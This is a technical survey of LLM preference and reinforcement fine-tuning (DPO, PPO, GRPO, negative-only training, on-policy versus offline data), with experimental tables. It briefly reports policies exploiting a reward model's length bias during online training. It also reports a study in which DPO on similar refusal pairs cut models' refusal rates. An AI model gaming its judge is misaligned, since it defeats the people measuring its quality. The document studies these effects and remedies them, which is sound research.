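Comparing imitation with GRPO can't isolate the effect of training on wrong answers, because the two methods usually differ in other ways too. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) classed each method by whether it samples new answers during training, makes several updates from each sample, and has a negative gradient. They then tested these features separately and in combination.

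Their experiments began with a toy problem in which the policy chose a string of ten symbols from an alphabet of 100 and received the string's exact reward. Next, they trained language models to write answers of a certain length. A reward model learned from preference pairs scored the answers, but the researchers could check true quality by measuring the answers' length. The last and most realistic experiments used AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, two collections of everyday requests with preference data, with a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judges.

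The length experiments had three versions, and the results depended on which lengths the training favoured:

| Task | Preferred answers | Common under the reference model? | Effect of fresher samples on PPO | DPO against imitation, both offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode Length | Close to the average length | Yes | Almost none | About equal |
| Min Length | As short as possible | No | Faster and better | DPO well ahead |
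| Skew Length | As short as possible, with 95% of the preference data artificially shortened | No | Faster and better, with wider gaps | DPO well ahead |

The toy problem showed the same pattern. Fresh samples and negative gradients help most when the reference model rarely writes high-reward answers. When it already writes them often, simple offline imitation can do nearly as well.

### Fresh samples

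Tajwar and colleagues varied how fresh the samples were by changing how many answers the policy generated at a time, while using 64 answers in every update. When it generated 64, every update used answers from the current policy. When it generated 256, they made four updates before sampling again, so the last one used answers from a policy three updates old. Fresher samples also helped two other methods: REINFORCE, and a form of imitation that weights each answer by an exponential function of its reward. Both results held on AlpacaFarm with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model.

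These gains required no extra human judgements, because the reward model had learned from the same preference pairs that the offline methods used. Fresh sampling helps by letting the policy reach good answers in stages. Suppose shorter answers are better, the reference model's answers average 200 words, and the shortest of four is usually about 150. Offline imitation pulls the policy towards 150. But a policy that has learned to write 150 words will sometimes write 110, and the reward model can score that answer even though the reference model would almost never have produced it.

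PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one. Imitating the best of n answers worked better with two updates per sample, but too many made it worse. Imitation lacks PPO's clipping, so it keeps pulling the policy back towards the older version that generated the samples.

### Negative gradients, alone and with fresh samples

The cleanest test of the negative gradient comes from the toy problem. Tajwar and colleagues added one term to the loss of offline best-of-n imitation to lower the probability of worse answers. This improved the results for both reward functions and closed the gap to IPO, a close relative of DPO, but also moved the policy further from the reference model. In an even simpler version with one-symbol answers, plain imitation beat IPO when the reference model already favoured the best answers.

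On AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, offline DPO raised the gold reward more than supervised fine-tuning on the winner of each pair. Online DPO combines pushing down worse answers with training on fresh samples, which the reward model ranks. It beat offline DPO, PPO and imitation with fresh samples on the Min Length and Skew Length tasks, while all the methods tied on Mode Length.

Combining sampling with the negative gradient therefore helps more than using either alone, because sampling finds better answers and the negative gradient moves probability onto them faster. Tajwar and colleagues did not examine how the quality of the reward model affects this result, and their largest policy had 7 billion parameters. They also caution that online DPO may not beat PPO in every setting.

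### Why the methods move probability differently

Tajwar and colleagues explain their results with the two directions of the KL divergence. Let $q$ be the ideal policy and $p$ the current one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Offline imitation minimises the forward KL. Reinforcement learning on fresh samples minimises a version of the reverse KL. Imitation with fresh samples does too, even though it has no negative gradient.

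If every answer has its own adjustable number, one training step of size $\eta$ changes the logarithm of an answer's probability by

$$\text{forward: }\;\eta\,(q-p),\qquad \text{reverse: }\;\eta\,p\Big[\log\frac{q}{p}+\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)\Big]$$

plus a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The forward step is largest for the answer furthest below its target. The reverse step is multiplied by $p$, so an answer that the policy rarely writes hardly moves, however good it is.

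Suppose there are two equally good answers, A and B, and one bad answer, C. The policy already writes A more often than B. Four steps with $\eta=1$ give:

| Answer | Start | Target | After four forward steps | After four reverse steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 10% | 45% | 47.7% | 66.7% |
| B (good) | 2% | 45% | 22.7% | 6.1% |
| C (bad) | 88% | 10% | 29.6% | 27.3% |

Both methods move about 70% of the probability onto good answers. The forward steps spread it over A and B, while the reverse steps put most of it on A. With enough steps both would reach the target, but real training usually stops long before that. Concentrating on one good answer is useful if users want one reliable reply, but it is a drawback if the next round needs variety.

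The negative gradient in offline DPO has an effect similar to minimising the reverse KL, although offline DPO does not minimise it. Lowering the loser's probability shifts probability to other answers, mostly those the policy already favours. Tajwar and colleagues prove that a negative gradient can raise the winner's probability faster than imitation alone. The proof requires that updates which raise the winner's probability do not, on average, also raise the loser's. This condition often fails when the two answers are similar.

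### When both answers become less likely

The DPO loss constrains only the gap between the better and worse answers, so both can become less likely while the loss improves. The lost probability then goes to answers outside the pair. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the better answer's probability during this kind of training.

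This happens because answers share the model's weights. If every answer had its own adjustable number, a DPO step would always make the winner more likely. A language model scores each word by comparing its internal state with that word's vector. Suppose each vector is a single number: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". To make "No" more likely relative to "Never", training moves the internal state in the direction of the difference between them, −1 − (−2) = +1. A step of size 1 then changes the score of "Never" by −2, of "No" by −1 and of "Yes" by +1.

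If the model initially gave "No" a probability of 85%, "Never" 10% and "Yes" 5%, it now gives them 67.7%, 2.9% and 29.4%. The loss is designed to raise the ratio of "No" to "Never", which has risen from 8.5 to 23. But "Yes" has also become almost six times as likely as before.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models, even when they trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Other cases were harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but most of the gain went to variants such as "yes". These experiments rule out some earlier explanations that attributed the effect to large datasets or long answers.

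Tajwar and colleagues saw displacement in full-scale training too. On AlpacaFarm, with the 1.4-billion-parameter model, DPO lowered the probability of both winners and losers but raised the gold reward more than imitation did. On UltraFeedback, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, winners became more likely and losers less likely. The researchers suggest that the UltraFeedback pairs were easier to separate because their answers came from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In both experiments, imitating only the winners made winners and losers more likely.

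### Which pairs cause it

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts displacement. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's internal states as it reads the winner, and $H_l$ the same sum for the loser. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

where the first term is the inner product, which is large when the two sums point the same way. A higher score means that lowering the loser is more likely to lower the winner as well.

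To test this, they trained models on sets of 512 pairs with low, middling or high scores. The winners' probabilities fell more in sets with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring sets. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. Two answers can therefore be worded differently and still be hard for the model to separate.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests a related cause, in which changing the probability of one answer also changes the probability of others with similar meaning. In its test of a single training step, the probability of an unrelated answer barely changed.

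Displacement is riskier when few answers are acceptable. On an open-ended request, the probability that the preferred answer loses may go to an equally good paraphrase. On a mathematics problem, most other answers are wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several works in which DPO damaged mathematical reasoning.

Pushing down worse answers can also weaken safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge preferred refusals. Because the models already refused most requests, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and training had to push one down. On the training requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on held-out requests. Training only on pairs of two refusals,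 or only on pairs of two harmful answers, also reduced refusals.

### Remedies

Choosing pairs whose two answers were more distinct worked best in Razin and colleagues' tests. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and the models then refused more often than before training. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more brought the problem back. Training on a separate set of human-labelled answers from a variety of models also avoided displacement.

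Another remedy adds a term to the DPO loss that trains the model to imitate the winning answer. This stopped the fall in refusals, but it raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. A related approach replaces the gap between the two answers with a separate term for each. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) used such a loss, APO-zero, because its pairs differed by as little as one noun phrase. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead explores alternatives to the KL term in the objective that DPO's loss is derived from.

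Drawing fresh samples during training should help, because an unwanted answer that gains probability will start to appear among the samples, where the judge can mark it down. In the refusal experiment, a model that had begun to comply would produce more pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer, which are easier to separate. But Razin and colleagues did not test this. Their pairs were sampled from the model before training, so starting with the model's own answers is not enough protection.

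A filter that removes every similar pair could also remove the most informative mistakes. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work in which a model learned much more from near-miss wrong answers than from random ones. This finding may be compatible with the evidence for using dissimilar pairs, since a near miss in reasoning need not have a high CHES score.

### A teacher's wrong answers

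Developers often train a small model on a larger model's correct solutions and discard the incorrect ones. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, used both. They first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 78,000 correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1, then trained it on 53,000 pairs, each containing one correct and one incorrect solution.

DPO improved the model but was fragile. With a weak KL constraint ($\beta=0.001$), accuracy rose highest but then collapsed at some learning rates. The probabilities of correct and incorrect solutions fell sharply together, as in likelihood displacement. A stronger constraint prevented the collapse but lowered the best accuracy.

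Their own loss, REDI, drops the reference model and gives the incorrect solution less weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{REDI}}=-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}+\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens. At $\alpha=0$ the loss is plain imitation, and at $\alpha=1$ both solutions count equally. With a high learning rate, training collapsed at $\alpha=1$ but stayed stable at $\alpha=0.8$.

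Average accuracy on five benchmarks was:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Imitation, 3 passes over the data | 41.9% |
| Imitation, 5 passes | 45.8% |
| 3 passes, then DPO | 47.2% |
| 3 passes, then REDI with α = 1 | 47.7% |
| 3 passes, then REDI with α = 0.8 | 48.3% |
| 5 passes, then REDI with α = 0.8 | 49.5% |

The fairest estimate of the gain from using incorrect solutions is 3.7 points, from 45.8% to 49.5%, because imitation levelled off after about five passes. Comparing with the three-pass model overstates their value, since two more passes of imitation would have produced much of the same improvement. The accuracies of the two REDI weights are within about two standard errors of each other, so the experiment supports the lower weight more for its stability than for its accuracy.

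### Training only on wrong answers

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compares training that only raises the probability of correct answers with training that only lowers the probability of incorrect ones. In each step, the current policy generated eight answers to each of 1,024 mathematics problems. The positive-only version uses PPO's ratio and clip, so it is very close to RAFT++.

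They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k at higher k is also the accuracy that best-of-k would reach with a perfect judge, so it indicates how much another round of selection could find. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the averages over their three benchmarks were:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
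| None | 36.8 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Positive only | 49.4 | 62.7 | 75.7 |
| Negative only | 48.9 | 69.8 | 83.4 |
| PPO | 49.0 | 67.9 | 79.0 |
| GRPO | 49.4 | 68.0 | 81.0 |
| Both, positives at one tenth weight | 49.7 | 70.0 | 83.6 |

Positive-only training ties with GRPO in single-answer accuracy, consistent with the near-tie between RAFT++ and GRPO in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. Given 16 tries, however, the positive-only model solved fewer problems than the untrained one, while the negative-only model solved more. The differences at 256 tries are less certain because two of the benchmarks are so small that a single problem changes their scores by 2.5 or 3.3 points.

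Positive-only training did much worse on a second model, Qwen3-4B, which Zhu and colleagues trained with its long-reasoning "thinking" mode switched off. Negative-only training and GRPO raised the model's MATH accuracy to about 94%, almost the level it reaches in thinking mode, but positive-only training brought no improvement and lowered some scores. Raising the probability of correct answers seems to have strengthened the model's usual short style, when a different style would have worked better.

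Negative-only training can improve accuracy because the model already ranks many good alternatives highly. When an update lowers one token's score, the other tokens' scores rise in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose a wrong answer used a token with probability 50%, and the alternatives have 30%, 15% and 5%. The relative changes in score are −0.25 for the token used and +0.15, +0.075 and +0.025 for the alternatives, so the most likely alternative gains most. The update is also small when the model is nearly certain. The score of a token at 99%, such as an obvious piece of grammar, falls by only 0.0099 on the same scale. Once the model stops making a mistake, that mistake no longer appears among the samples, so training stops pushing it down.

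Pushing down worse answers would help less in a model whose alternative answers are poor. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics. Performance fell noticeably when negative-only training ran for hundreds of steps. Including correct answers at one tenth of their usual weight avoided that decline.

REDI does the opposite and gives incorrect answers less weight. This may be because the incorrect answers come from different sources. REDI keeps pushing down a fixed set of another model's mistakes, including some its student would rarely make. Zhu and colleagues push down mistakes the current policy has just made, and can see from new samples what replaced them.

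### Effects on entropy

Jin, Gao and colleagues ran a similar test with GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025). They trained one run only on tokens with zero or positive advantage, and another only on tokens with zero or negative advantage. Entropy ended at 0.015 in the positive run and 0.88 in the negative run.

The policy mostly samples tokens it already favours. Raising the probability of those tokens narrows its choices further, while lowering it makes the alternatives more likely. In this experiment, mathematics accuracy, averaged over 64 attempts per problem, was 42.3% with only positive updates and 42.7% with only negative ones. Ordinary GRPO, which uses both, reached 44.1% to 45.0%, depending on how many updates it made per batch. Either kind of update alone therefore gave most of the gain, but less than the two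 together.

Negative-only training kept entropy high, so the model's answers stayed varied, but some of that variety did not help on tasks outside mathematics. With 64 attempts per problem, the negative run solved 73.5% of mathematics problems and the positive run solved 67.7%. On two benchmarks outside mathematics, the negative run scored 44.3%, below both the positive run (52.5%) and the untrained model (55.3%).

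These results seem to contradict Tajwar and colleagues' theory, in which negative gradients concentrate probability, but the effect depends on how likely the answer being pushed down already is. Suppose a policy gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, each set by its own adjustable score (a logit), and training takes one step of size 1 to lower the log-probability of one answer. Lowering the first evens out the distribution to 44%, 44% and 12%. Lowering the last concentrates probability on the first, giving 71%, 26% and 3%. Wrong answers newly sampled from the policy consist mostly of tokens it already makes likely, whereas stored rejected answers may already be unlikely. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found the same pattern in training. Stronger penalties on likely tokens in wrong answers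 raised entropy, while stronger penalties on unlikely ones reduced it.

### Does negative-only training work in general?

Tang and colleagues repeated the positive-only and negative-only comparison on three models, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, as the method that uses both:

- On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, each half helped, but less than the two together. Negative-only training matched DAPO at 32 attempts and did not beat it.
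- On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, either half alone made reasoning worse.
- On Qwen3-8B-Base, positive-only training taught the model to guess answers without working them out. Negative-only training made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text, because it kept moving probability away from likely tokens without showing the model where it should go.

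The strong results for negative-only training therefore depend on the model, as do those for imitation. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Tang and colleagues got the best validation results when they gave positive updates half the weight of negative ones. Zhu and colleagues also favored giving negative updates more weight, but by a different amount.

Studies also disagree about whether to train on prompts with only wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues found that these prompts caused most of the harm when they trained a Llama model with REINFORCE, but Zhu and colleagues included them when training Qwen and got good results. The difference may be due to Qwen's stronger mathematical knowledge, which makes probability taken from a wrong answer more likely to move to a right one.

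### When only the failures are certain

Most of these experiments used a judge that could recognise correct answers, but many practical checks can only detect errors. For example, a program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still contain a bug. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found that among Qwen3-4B's programs that passed the public tests, 20.7% were wrong on CodeContests and 64.5% on TACO, two sets of coding problems.

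Their method, NOPO, lowers the probability of answers that fail and never directly raises the probability of answers that pass. It has two safeguards. First, the push weakens as an answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, which limits how far training suppresses it. Second, NOPO multiplies each push by the share of answers to that prompt that passed. If two of eight pass, the weight is 0.25. If none pass, training skips the prompt, which Xiong and colleagues' results support.

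Across coding, logic and mathematics benchmarks, average pass@16 was:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | 48.3 |
| Both, with less weight on positives | 50.7 | 48.8 |
| NOPO | 52.9 | 52.1 |

NOPO came first in nine of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. These scores show that the value of negative updates depends on the judge as well as the model. With a partial check, imitation would train on every faulty program that happened to pass, while NOPO uses passing programs only to decide how strongly to push down the failures. The scores don't show that NOPO gives the best single answer, because pass@16 favours methods that preserve variety.

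## Must the answers come from the model being trained?

In Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, fresh samples improved several methods even though the reward model had learned only from the preference pairs that the offline methods used. This is puzzling because, by the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing a dataset can lose information about its source but cannot add any.

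*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, training against such a reward model leads to the same policy as offline DPO. Suppose $r$ is the reward model that best fits the pairs, and $\pi^*$ is its ideal policy. By the algebra behind DPO, the implicit scores of $\pi^*$ for any two answers to a prompt differ by exactly as much as $r$'s scores do, so $\pi^*$ fits the stored preferences as well as $r$ does. If another policy fit them better, its implicit score would be a better reward model than $r$, contradicting the choice of $r$ as the best fit. Offline DPO would therefore also arrive at $\pi^*$.

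The proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of scores. It also applies only to judges trained on the stored pairs. In mathematics, an automatic check against a known solution correctly grades every new answer, so fresh samples add information.

### The same loss with two sources of answers

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the same loss throughout (IPO, a close relative of DPO) and changed only the source of the answers. The offline runs used stored pairs of answers, while the online runs used pairs that the current policy had just written and a learned preference model had ranked. A separate "golden" model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human raters, labelling the stored pairs and judging the finished policies.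 The policies and the learned preference model had 770 million parameters each.

They plotted each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting model on four tasks: summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chat Arena, a set of answers that people had compared side by side. In both online and offline runs, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy drifted, a pattern called over-optimisation. Online policies generally did better at the same divergence, and their peak win rate was higher on all four tasks. Tuning doesn't explain the gap, because the online runs used a single setting, while the offline results came from a range of learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths.

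Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations:

| Possible reason offline training does worse | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The stored answers cover too narrow a range | Train offline on all the pairs from an online run, in shuffled order | Little improvement, except on Chat Arena |
| The stored answers are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
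| The policy is less accurate than a preference model at telling good answers from bad | Compare each policy's accuracy with its win rate | Preference models were more accurate, but a policy's accuracy did not predict its win rate |
| The loss compares two answers | Imitate only the winner of each pair | The gap remained, except on Chat Arena |
| The policy is too small | Train policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly but did not close |

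Offline training on the online run's pairs in their original order makes the same updates as the online run, because it starts from the same weights and uses the same batches. In the shuffling test, changing only the order of the pairs removed most of online training's advantage, though a little shuffling did no harm. A pair therefore seems to stay useful for some time after the policy generates it, but not for the whole of training.

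Timing matters because training on a pair has little effect on what the policy writes if it would almost never write either answer. Suppose a policy gives each of two stored answers a probability of 0.05%, and training raises the winner to 0.09% and lowers the loser to 0.01%. The winner is now nine times as likely as the loser, but the policy still writes something else 99.9% of the time, and the training has not improved those other answers.

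Tang and colleagues found results consistent with this. They used each policy as a classifier, checking whether its implicit score was higher for the preferred answer. Offline policies classified 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly. Online policies did no better than chance, but wrote better answers than the offline policies. The preferred answers in the stored pairs became less likely in every run, most of all in the offline runs. This resembles the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues describe.

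They also varied which policies wrote the stored pairs, with the golden model labelling all of them. Offline training worked best when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. Pairing answers from two later policies of different quality did not help. This explains why the starting model learned so little from the finished online policy's excellent answers, which were too far from anything it would write itself.

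Two results limit the timing explanation. When the loss trained the model to imitate only the winning answer, offline training on the shuffled online data matched online training. With larger policies, training on shuffled data also came closer to online results on two of the three tasks tested. For larger models, the range of answers may therefore matter more and their order less. But producing the shuffled data requires running online training first.

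### How often to refresh the samples

If a pair stays useful for a while, the policy does not need to write new answers for every update. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this by comparing offline, semi-online and online training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For everyday requests, they used an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, and 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT.

The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and scores on two benchmarks of everyday requests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the evaluator:

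| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

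Offline DPO achieved about half of the available gain on Math500 and about a quarter on AlpacaEval. Every method that refreshed its samples did better. On mathematics, the differences among those methods are too small to rank them, since the standard errors on Math500 are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, and refreshing every 100 updates was as good as refreshing at every step. On everyday requests, the semi-online runs came close to online DPO, except that the run refreshed every 10 updates did clearly worse on Arena-Hard. But when GPT-4 was the evaluator, that run nearly matched online DPO on Arena-Hard, scoring 59.4 against 60.1.

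In the mathematics comparison, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model along with the generator in the semi-online and online DPO runs, but kept it fixed in the offline run. A fixed reference holds the policy closer to its starting point, so part of the five-point gap on Math500 may come from the reference model instead of the samples. On everyday requests, they kept the reference fixed in all the DPO runs and the gap was much larger, so those results are better evidence that fresh samples help.

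Those results still don't explain why a reward model trained only on the stored pairs would help. Athene-RM-8B was trained on other preference data, so each refresh added information that the offline run never received. The experiment shows only that scoring the current policy's answers with a good external reward model is worthwhile.

### What the judge rewards

Fresh samples also give the policy more chances to exploit the judge's faults. The reward model favoured long answers, and answers generally grew longer during training in the online and semi-online runs. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore chose the checkpoint with the highest reward after adjusting for length. The AlpacaEval scores above are also corrected for length, so longer answers are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

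Improvement did not carry over between everyday requests and mathematics. Online DPO on everyday requests alone cut Math500 accuracy from 47.4 to 35.0. Training a model on mathematics first and then on everyday requests lowered its accuracy to 33.3. Training on both kinds of prompt together, each with its own judge, avoided this loss. The resulting model scored 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 58.7 and 62.8 from training on each task separately.

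### Keeping online DPO stable

Online DPO sometimes diverged suddenly. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced the problem by raising a constant in the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each gradient by an estimate of its usual size plus a small number, $\epsilon$, which prevents division by zero. With $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, a gradient whose usual size is $10^{-6}$ still produces 99% of a full step, so the weights keep moving when there is almost nothing left to learn. With $\epsilon=10^{-4}$, the value they used for mathematics, the same gradient produces about 1% of a full step. Training then converges more slowly, but a higher learning rate can make up for that.

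On mathematics, answers could also shrink until accuracy fell. Early in training, the model's short answers were correct more often than its long ones, so the pairs tended to favour short answers. When the reference model stayed fixed, the policy's answers became extremely short. Updating the reference model along with the generator prevented this collapse, and answers then gradually grew longer. On everyday requests, a fixed reference model did not cause this problem, but training was too unstable when samples were refreshed only every 100 updates. With 1,000 prompts and 32 per batch, 100 updates meant about three passes over all the prompts.

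The loss of entropy was harder to fix. Entropy fell substantially in every semi-online and online mathematics run, with both DPO and GRPO, and fell less on everyday requests. Lanchantin and colleagues added a reward for keeping entropy high, but no setting kept it stable throughout training. The offline run showed no decline, but this proves little because they measured entropy on answers from the unchanged starting model.

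Adding an imitation loss on the winning answer did not help, apparently because the winners' probabilities had not fallen much without it. Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one and combining DPO with GRPO each performed about the same as using one random pair. Increasing GRPO's group size from 4 answers to 8 raised Math500 accuracy from 55.7 to 58.1, while 12 answers gave 57.6.

### When judging is easier than writing

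Swamy and colleagues returned to the case in which all the guidance comes from one set of preferences. They trained Pythia models to summarise posts, starting the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint and using the DPO loss throughout. For the "online" runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest and lowest. The policy wrote all the summaries before this training began, so they were not refreshed as it changed.

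GPT-4o compared the results with summaries written by people. The win rates, averaged over three training runs, were:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the stored pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| The same, with two passes over the pairs | 52.2% | – |
| DPO on the fine-tuned model's own summaries | 56.1% | 60.8% |
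| DPO on the stored pairs, then on the resulting model's own summaries | 59.3% | 59.4% |

One round of training on the model's own summaries beat training on the stored pairs by about six points at both model sizes, with no new human judgements. The idealised theory therefore fails in practice, and Swamy and colleagues looked for the reason in how hard each model's task is to learn.

Their explanation is that judging a summary can be simpler than writing one. They compare it to a maze, where checking that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall is easier than knowing the right turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a reward model can learn a simple rule from limited preferences. Training on its scores then steers the policy towards answers that follow the rule. Offline DPO has to learn the more complicated task of writing summaries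 directly from the same preferences.

The DPO policy is mathematically a judge as well, but a more complicated one. To choose the next token, it needs a value for every way the answer could continue. With $\beta=1$ and no reference model, the value of a partial answer is

$$Q(x,y_{\le t})=\log\sum_{y'\text{ starting with }y_{\le t}}\exp\big(r(x,y')\big)$$

where the sum covers all the complete answers $y'$ that begin with the tokens written so far. Suppose one opening word can lead to answers with rewards of 3 or 0, and another leads to two answers with a reward of 2. The values of the openings are 3.05 and 2.69, so the ideal policy picks the first 59% of the time. A reward model needs only the scores of the four finished answers. The policy has to summarise everything that might follow each word, and a real answer has far too many continuations to list.

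### Tests of this explanation

Several measurements support the idea. On held-out preferences, the explicit reward model with 1.4 billion parameters reached a likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for the judge implied by DPO and 0.567 for a DPO-style judge without the reference model. When choosing the best of up to 25 summaries from a policy with 6.9 billion parameters, a reward model with 1.4 billion also did almost as well as one with 6.9 billion.

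Swamy and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations. If extra samples helped by making optimisation easier, more of them should help further, but using nearly three times as many prompts raised the win rate by only about half a point. The variety of the human data does not explain the gap either, because a gap remained when the fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote all the stored summaries and GPT-4o labelled them. DPO on these pairs reached 56.8%, and another round on the resulting model's own summaries, ranked by a reward model, raised this to 65.2%.

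If the explanation is right, fresh samples should stop helping when writing is as easy as judging. For two-word summaries, offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round on fresh samples raised this to 23.2%, a much smaller gain than with full-length summaries. Swamy and colleagues then made judging harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a hidden, human-written summary the model reproduced in order. Fresh samples changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass over the stored pairs raised it to 0.358.

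The ROUGE-L test is weaker evidence than it looks. A reward model can't infer the exact wording of a summary it has never seen, so its rankings may have been poor. Fresh samples would then fail because the reward model was unreliable, whether or not judging is usually simpler than writing. The two-word test avoids this problem, but it covers one small model and an artificial task. The hypothesis also implies that the gap will disappear once there are enough preferences to teach the policy directly. In a separate set of runs, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points however much of the dataset Swamy and colleagues used, so they never reached the amount at which it would disappear.

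### Using the judge without new samples

If the explicit judge provides most of the benefit, training might gain it without generating any new answers. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) tested this idea in a controlled experiment with Pythia models and a golden reward model that labelled conversations for helpfulness and harmlessness. Repeated DPO with new samples beat offline DPO, even though both started with the same data. An explicit preference model predicted the golden model's preferences more closely than DPO's implicit judge did, and ranked newly generated answers more accurately.

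Their method, DP3O, trains an explicit preference model and uses its probabilities as labels for the stored pairs. Ordinary DPO treats every recorded preference as certain, so its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two implicit scores widens. If the label is instead a probability $p$ that the first answer is better, the loss becomes

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the implicit scores. This loss is lowest at $\Delta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A doubtful preference with $p=0.6$ therefore has a target gap of only 0.41, while a clear one with $p=0.95$ has a target of 2.94. DP3O mixes these soft labels with the original ones, in case the preference model is wrong.

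Zhang, Zhou and Cai report that DP3O performs about as well as repeated DPO with 42% less training time. This suggests that the policy can get much of the benefit of an explicit judge without fresh samples. They add that learning from the policy's own answers is probably also part of the explanation, and Tang and colleagues' shuffling test supports this. An explicit preference model had already labelled the shuffled pairs, yet offline training on them still fell short of online training. Those were win-or-lose labels, so the test doesn't show how well soft labels would have worked.

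### When another model's answers work better

All these experiments began with a policy whose own answers were reasonable material to learn from. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that this is not always so. They trained several models with DPO, either on the answers stored in UltraFeedback or on the model's own. The same judge, PairRM, ranked both sets. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval after one round, and how often PairRM preferred the untrained model's own answers to the stored ones:

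| Model | Before | After stored answers | After its own answers | Own answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B, fine-tuned only | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% | 35% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 22% |

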